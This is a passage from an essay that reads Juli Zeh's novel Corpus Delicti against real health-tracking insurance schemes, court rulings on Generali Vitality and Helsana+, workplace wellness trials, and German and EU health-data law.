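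Hermann objects that the rebels do much the same. Moritz praises pain, intoxication and failure, but his speech ends with a wish for complete power over his own existence. Mia never learns to enjoy her body. She bites a policeman, cuts the chip out of her arm and demands a cigarette before her sentence is carried out, and Hermann sees each act as serving a cause. Even the resistance group calls itself the Right to Illness rather than claiming a right to pleasure. In his view, the novel offers only two ways of treating the body, authoritarian control and rebellious self-destruction, and in both the mind controls the body.

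This is a serious problem for Zeh because her stated conviction covers happiness and identity as well as freedom. Much of what Moritz values, such as smoking, sex and wading in the river, is physical. The character who argues most openly for freedom therefore gives little support to the idea that happiness depends on the mind and not on the body. Her premise also gives a runner little reason to pay attention to a sore knee. Self-tracking might encourage more attention to the body, at least for the participant who told Krzeminska that it was a way of "sharpening my senses".

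Zeh has answered only part of this objection, with her remark that politics should address the mind "in the first place". One can defend her further by separating who decides from what matters. A free person who decides to rest the knee, enjoy a meal or ignore the sleep score is still making their own decision. That is enough to support her case against outside control, which doesn't depend on the stronger claim about happiness, but it doesn't answer the objection to that claim.

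*Verkörperungen der (Ohn-)Macht bei Juli Zeh* offers another reading, in which the bodies in her fiction are passive objects of power but also respond in ways of their own. Mia's first offence fits this reading, because her body shows her grief before she has any political objection to the METHOD.

### A novel built to fit its thesis

Hermann also finds the rule of the mind in the way the book is written. The verdict at the beginning removes much of the suspense, the characters argue at length, and a detached narrator comments on the storytelling, so readers analyse Mia's suffering more than they share it. He also cites harsher criticism from Henk de Berg, who calls the novel abstract in the bad sense and its characters flat, and from the reviewer Schmidt, who finds them so sterile that they might have gargled with disinfectant.

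Zeh concedes much of this and attributes some of it to the book's origin as a play, which left it with short, scene-like chapters, few characters and a lot of dialogue. For a while she considered rewriting it all as a thriller, but her husband felt that it worked best as it was. She also defends political fiction against the charge that it reaches only people who already agree. She says that such readers may have thought they were alone or even slightly mad, and that a novel can feel like coming home.

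That explains why the book moves readers and why teachers find it useful, but the plot isn't evidence of how real health institutions behave. Zeh arranged the transplant, the false DNA match and the state's claim to infallibility so that the METHOD would have to fail. A real insurer or health ministry can admit a mistake and change its rules.

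## Does voluntary tracking turn into pressure? Insurers, employers and the law

Katrin and Jonas are invented, but insurers have offered arrangements like theirs for years. A behaviour-based tariff is an insurance contract or bonus scheme that rewards customers for proving healthy behaviour, often with tracked data. Courts have ruled on two of these schemes, Generali Vitality in Germany and Helsana+ in Switzerland, and described in their judgments how each one works.

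### Generali Vitality and the missing status

The German dispute concerned disability insurance, which pays people an income when they can no longer do their job. Dialog, a Generali subsidiary, offered a version only to customers who also joined Vitality, a sister company's health programme. Members collect points for exercise and medical check-ups, and their total gives them bronze, silver, gold or platinum status. From the third year, this status helps determine the premium. According to OLG München's appeal judgment, *Unwirksamkeit von Überschuss- und Übermittlungsklausel in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2022), bronze could add 2 per cent to the previous year's premium and silver 0.75 per cent, while gold could take off 0.5 per cent and platinum 1.25 per cent.

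These changes compound. If nothing else changes and no contractual limit applies, a customer who starts at 100 euros a month will pay about 110 euros after five consecutive adjustments at bronze status, nearly 104 euros at silver and about 94 euros at platinum. Even silver customers, who have earned some points, pay more than before. The tariff therefore contains penalties as well as rewards, and a customer has to reach gold to avoid a penalty.

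Dialog funded the discounts from surpluses, the money left over when claims cost less than it had assumed. In a year without a surplus, even a platinum customer could get nothing. One customer's discount could also depend on how healthily the others lived.

Under the contract, Dialog would also treat customers as not having behaved healthily if it did not receive their status in time, for instance because they had left Vitality or objected to the transmission. Under this clause, Jonas's missing record would have counted as unhealthy behaviour.

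The consumer association Bund der Versicherten sued over both clauses and won at every stage, finally before the Federal Court of Justice on 12 June 2024. According to the news report *Streit um Fitness-Tarif*, the judges found the clauses opaque and unfair to customers, and therefore void. The Munich court had found that customers could not tell from the surplus clause how a change of status would affect their premium, so they could not judge when signing whether the tariff was worth it. It rejected the missing-data clause because customers bore the whole risk of a failed transmission, even when the insurer was to blame.

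Neither reason prevents an insurer from charging more to someone who refuses to send data. A court might uphold a narrower clause that covers only customers who leave the programme or object. The Federal Court of Justice did not declare such tariffs invalid in themselves, as Universität Münster noted in *Telematiktarife in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2024), the announcement of a lecture on the case.

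The Munich judges described the customer's healthy behaviour and data as a considerable advance payment and thought it unfair that the insurer might give nothing in return. Their reasoning is close to Zeh's idea of data as property, and neither helps people who would rather not sell their data.

The penalty for opting out falls mainly on people who once agreed to take part. Someone who dislikes the idea from the start can buy disability insurance without the Vitality option. But if a customer joins at thirty and wants to leave at forty-five, a new insurer will ask about their health and charge more for their age.

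Generali said it would change both clauses and that the ruling affected about 100 customers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Jogging enthusiasts may now enjoy decreased fees*, which appears to be a loose English version of an agency report. That figure excludes Vitality members with other contracts, but a tariff with so few customers puts hardly any pressure on everyone else.

### Helsana+ and the 75 francs

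Swiss residents must have basic health insurance, and each insurer must charge all its basic customers the same premium, apart from differences such as region and age group. Supplementary insurance is a private contract. The Helsana+ bonus scheme belongs to the Helsana group's supplementary insurer, but people who have only basic insurance with the group can join too. Participants earn points for healthy activities, social commitment and staying with the company, and exchange them for cash, goods or vouchers. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil vom 19. März 2019* (2019), the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's ruling on the scheme, puts the cash bonus for basic-only customers at no more than 75 francs a year.

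The app sent the insurer no health or movement data. Participants instead proved what they had done by, for example, uploading a photo, so the case is better evidence about bonuses than about wristbands.

The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner sued and won on one of two main points. Several times a year, Helsana+ automatically checked participants' details against the records of the group's basic insurers. Swiss law allowed those insurers to release the data only with written consent for the individual case, but participants had tapped a button in the app once to allow an unlimited number of checks. The consent was also too broad, because its wording covered any customer data the group had, although Helsana said it looked up only the postcode, date of birth and insurance number. The court ordered the company to stop using data from basic insurance and to delete within 30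 days what it had already collected.

The other point is closer to Zeh's concern. The commissioner argued that a bonus for basic-only customers amounted to a partial refund of their premium and so broke the equal-premium rule. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht replied that this rule exists to maintain solidarity between the sick and the healthy and does not protect privacy, so breaking it would not make the data processing unlawful. The judges saw no breach in any case, because the supplementary insurer paid the bonuses from its own funds and basic customers who stayed out paid nothing towards them. In the invented example, Jonas's premium rose because he and Katrin paid into the same pool, whereas the Swiss scheme kept the pools separate.

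The court also considered participation voluntary. It reasoned that people who withheld consent only missed out on the programme, and that a bonus of 75 francs was not improper pressure. The judges did not say how large a bonus would have to be to count as improper pressure.

Helsana (2019) announced that the court had found its approach compatible with health insurance law, and it reported more than 90,000 participants that March. The announcement overstates the ruling, because the judges said they could leave that question open. Nobody appealed, and the ruling became final in May, according to the commissioner's office (EDÖB, *Helsana+: Urteil wird rechtskräftig*, 2019).

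### When the employer is involved

A clearer case of a reward turning into a penalty comes from the United States, where many people get health insurance through their jobs. In 2018 West Virginia planned to enrol teachers and other public employees in Go365, a programme that awarded points for tracked exercise, among other things. Employees who didn't join or earned too few points would have paid 25 dollars more a month and a larger share of their medical bills. Teachers protested and the state withdrew the requirement. Within weeks the teachers were on strike over pay and insurance costs.

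The episode supports Zeh's fear that a bonus can easily become a surcharge, but it counts against her view that people stop noticing this kind of control, because the teachers noticed it immediately.

A German employer would find the plan difficult to copy because statutory health contributions depend on income. The Federal Data Protection Act also requires anyone judging whether an employee consented freely to consider how dependent that employee is on the employer. But under the same provision, an economic advantage for the employee counts as a sign that consent was free, whereas Zeh sees the reward as the source of the pressure.

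### Whether rewards improve health

Some pressure might be acceptable if it made people healthier. Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif designed the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study to test whether a typical employer programme does. In 2016 they invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to take part, and 4,834 completed the first survey. The researchers randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a new wellness programme and the other 1,534 to a control group that could not join. The programme consisted of a health screening, a questionnaire about health risks and a choice of activities such as fitness courses or help quitting smoking. The researchers also varied the rewards at random, and a participant could earn between 50 and 350 dollars in the first year.

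Without a payment, 47 per cent completed the screening and questionnaire. A payment of 100 dollars raised this to 59 per cent, but 200 dollars raised it only to 63 per cent. After two years, the programme had increased the number of people who had been screened, but had made no significant difference to medical spending, productivity, self-reported health or other health behaviour.

The study also showed that, in the year before the programme began, the people who later took part had lower medical costs and healthier habits than those who did not. This makes such programmes look successful, because an employer who compared the two groups afterwards would credit the programme with savings it had not produced. Attracting or keeping healthier staff may still pay off for a company, even if nobody's health improves.

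University employees are not typical of all workers, but Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker found much the same at an American warehouse retailer with about 33,000 employees. After 18 months, more of the staff at sites with a wellness programme said they exercised regularly than at other sites, but their clinical results and medical spending were no different.

Both programmes mainly rewarded screening and courses, so they are an imperfect test of a daily step target. Eric Finkelstein and colleagues ran a closer test, a trial with 800 employees in Singapore published in 2016. Some received only an activity tracker, while others also earned money for themselves or for charity over six months. Paying employees themselves raised activity most while the payments lasted, but the advantage had gone six months after they ended. Weight and blood pressure did not improve in any group.

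A newer American trial, reported by Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues in 2024, had better results. It included 1,062 adults who had heart disease or a high risk of it and walked about 5,000 steps a day at the start. All of them wore a tracker. One group began each week with $14 and lost $2 for every day they missed their target. After a year, they were walking roughly 490 steps a day more than the control group. The difference was about 540 steps for a group that played a game with points and levels, and about 870 for a group that had both the game and the money. Six months after the rewards stopped, only the group that had received both was still clearly ahead of the control group.

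That is a useful gain for someone with a weak heart, and it weakens any claim that tracked rewards achieve nothing. But the researchers measured steps and did not set out to show that fewer people had heart attacks. The Illinois and retail trials did examine medical spending and found no savings. If the insurer saves nothing, customers like Jonas pay for the discount.

### Bonuses under the solidarity principle

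Statutory health insurance covers about nine in ten people in Germany. Under its solidarity principle, members pay a percentage of their income up to a ceiling, regardless of their health. A marathon runner and a diabetic who earn the same salary and belong to the same fund therefore pay the same contribution.

Funds may still pay bonuses for check-ups, vaccinations and other healthy behaviour. AOK, a group of regional funds, pays members cash for activities they submit. Since 2018, Techniker Krankenkasse, the largest single fund, has also awarded bonus points for steps counted by a phone or wearable.

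German social law requires bonuses for healthy behaviour to pay for themselves in the medium term through the savings they produce. Funds must account for those savings to their supervisory authority at least every three years, and if there are none, they may not pay the bonus. In principle, this protects members like Jonas from paying for other people's rewards, but only if funds calculate the savings correctly. A fund that simply compared bonus collectors with everyone else could repeat the error that the Illinois researchers exposed and find savings where there were none.

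Some optional tariffs already depart further from solidarity. A fund may refund up to a twelfth of the year's contributions to members who chose such a tariff and needed hardly any treatment. This favours healthy people, whatever the reason for their good health.

German law contains a small version of the own-fault principle. A fund may ask members to share the cost of treating an illness that they caused deliberately or while committing a crime. It must do so when the illness results from a tattoo, a piercing or cosmetic surgery without a medical reason. These rules do not cover smoking, drinking or lack of exercise, so a fund cannot refuse to pay for Jonas's treatment because he has no step record. Zeh's prediction of refused claims has not come true in the statutory system, although the tattoo rule shows that lawmakers do not entirely reject making people help pay for illnesses they cause.

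Consent is a second barrier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and if a company relies on consent, that consent must be explicit and freely given. Consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without disadvantage. It is hard to say whether a lost discount counts as a disadvantage. The Swiss judges thought that people could still consent freely if refusing meant missing a small bonus, but EU law did not bind them, and 75 francs a year is a much weaker inducement than a disability premium that rises every year.

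### The patient record and the European Health Data Space

Since 2025, Germany's statutory health insurers have set up an electronic patient record for every member who does not object. Doctors have been required to add to it since October 2025. The record combines test results, medication lists and hospital letters, and so serves the medical purpose for which Woopen wanted more data. Members can object later, delete documents or block a particular practice's access. Because insurers create the record by default but members can refuse it, it falls between the voluntary disclosure and the compulsory collection that Zeh distinguished in 2011.

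The funds provide the record but may not read its medical contents. The law also forbids anyone to favour or disadvantage members because they have granted or refused access to it, so a fund may not offer a discount to members who open their records. This is a stronger safeguard than the court rulings on Vitality, where the insurer may still reward disclosure. However, parliament could repeal the ban by an ordinary majority, and the records would already exist.

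Funds have more freedom with their own billing data. Since 2024 they have been allowed to analyse it to warn individual members about a possible cancer risk or a dangerous combination of drugs, unless the member objects. Such a warning may save a life, and the fund may not raise the member's contribution for ignoring it. But an insurer now examines individual members' data for signs of illness without being asked.

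Legal limits also depend on secure technology. In December 2024, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed how outsiders could access patient records. The operators added safeguards before the national launch.

The rules for using patient data in research differ from those for treatment. German law provides for data from the patient record to be sent to a national research centre unless the patient objects, with a code replacing the patient's name. Companies as well as universities can apply to use the data, because a project's purpose matters more than who runs it. They may not use the data to make decisions about anyone's insurance contract.

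The European Health Data Space, a regulation on the exchange and reuse of health data, makes the same distinction across the EU. Approved users will be able to analyse health data, including data from wellness apps, in secure systems, and people will be able to opt out. The regulation forbids using this data to deny someone insurance, raise their premium or decide whether to offer them a job. It came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules apply only from March 2027, and the main ones on research from March 2029.

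The ban covers data that a company obtains through the research system. A disability insurer can still ask a customer directly for the same step count and offer a lower premium in return, as long as the contract is clear and the consent is valid.
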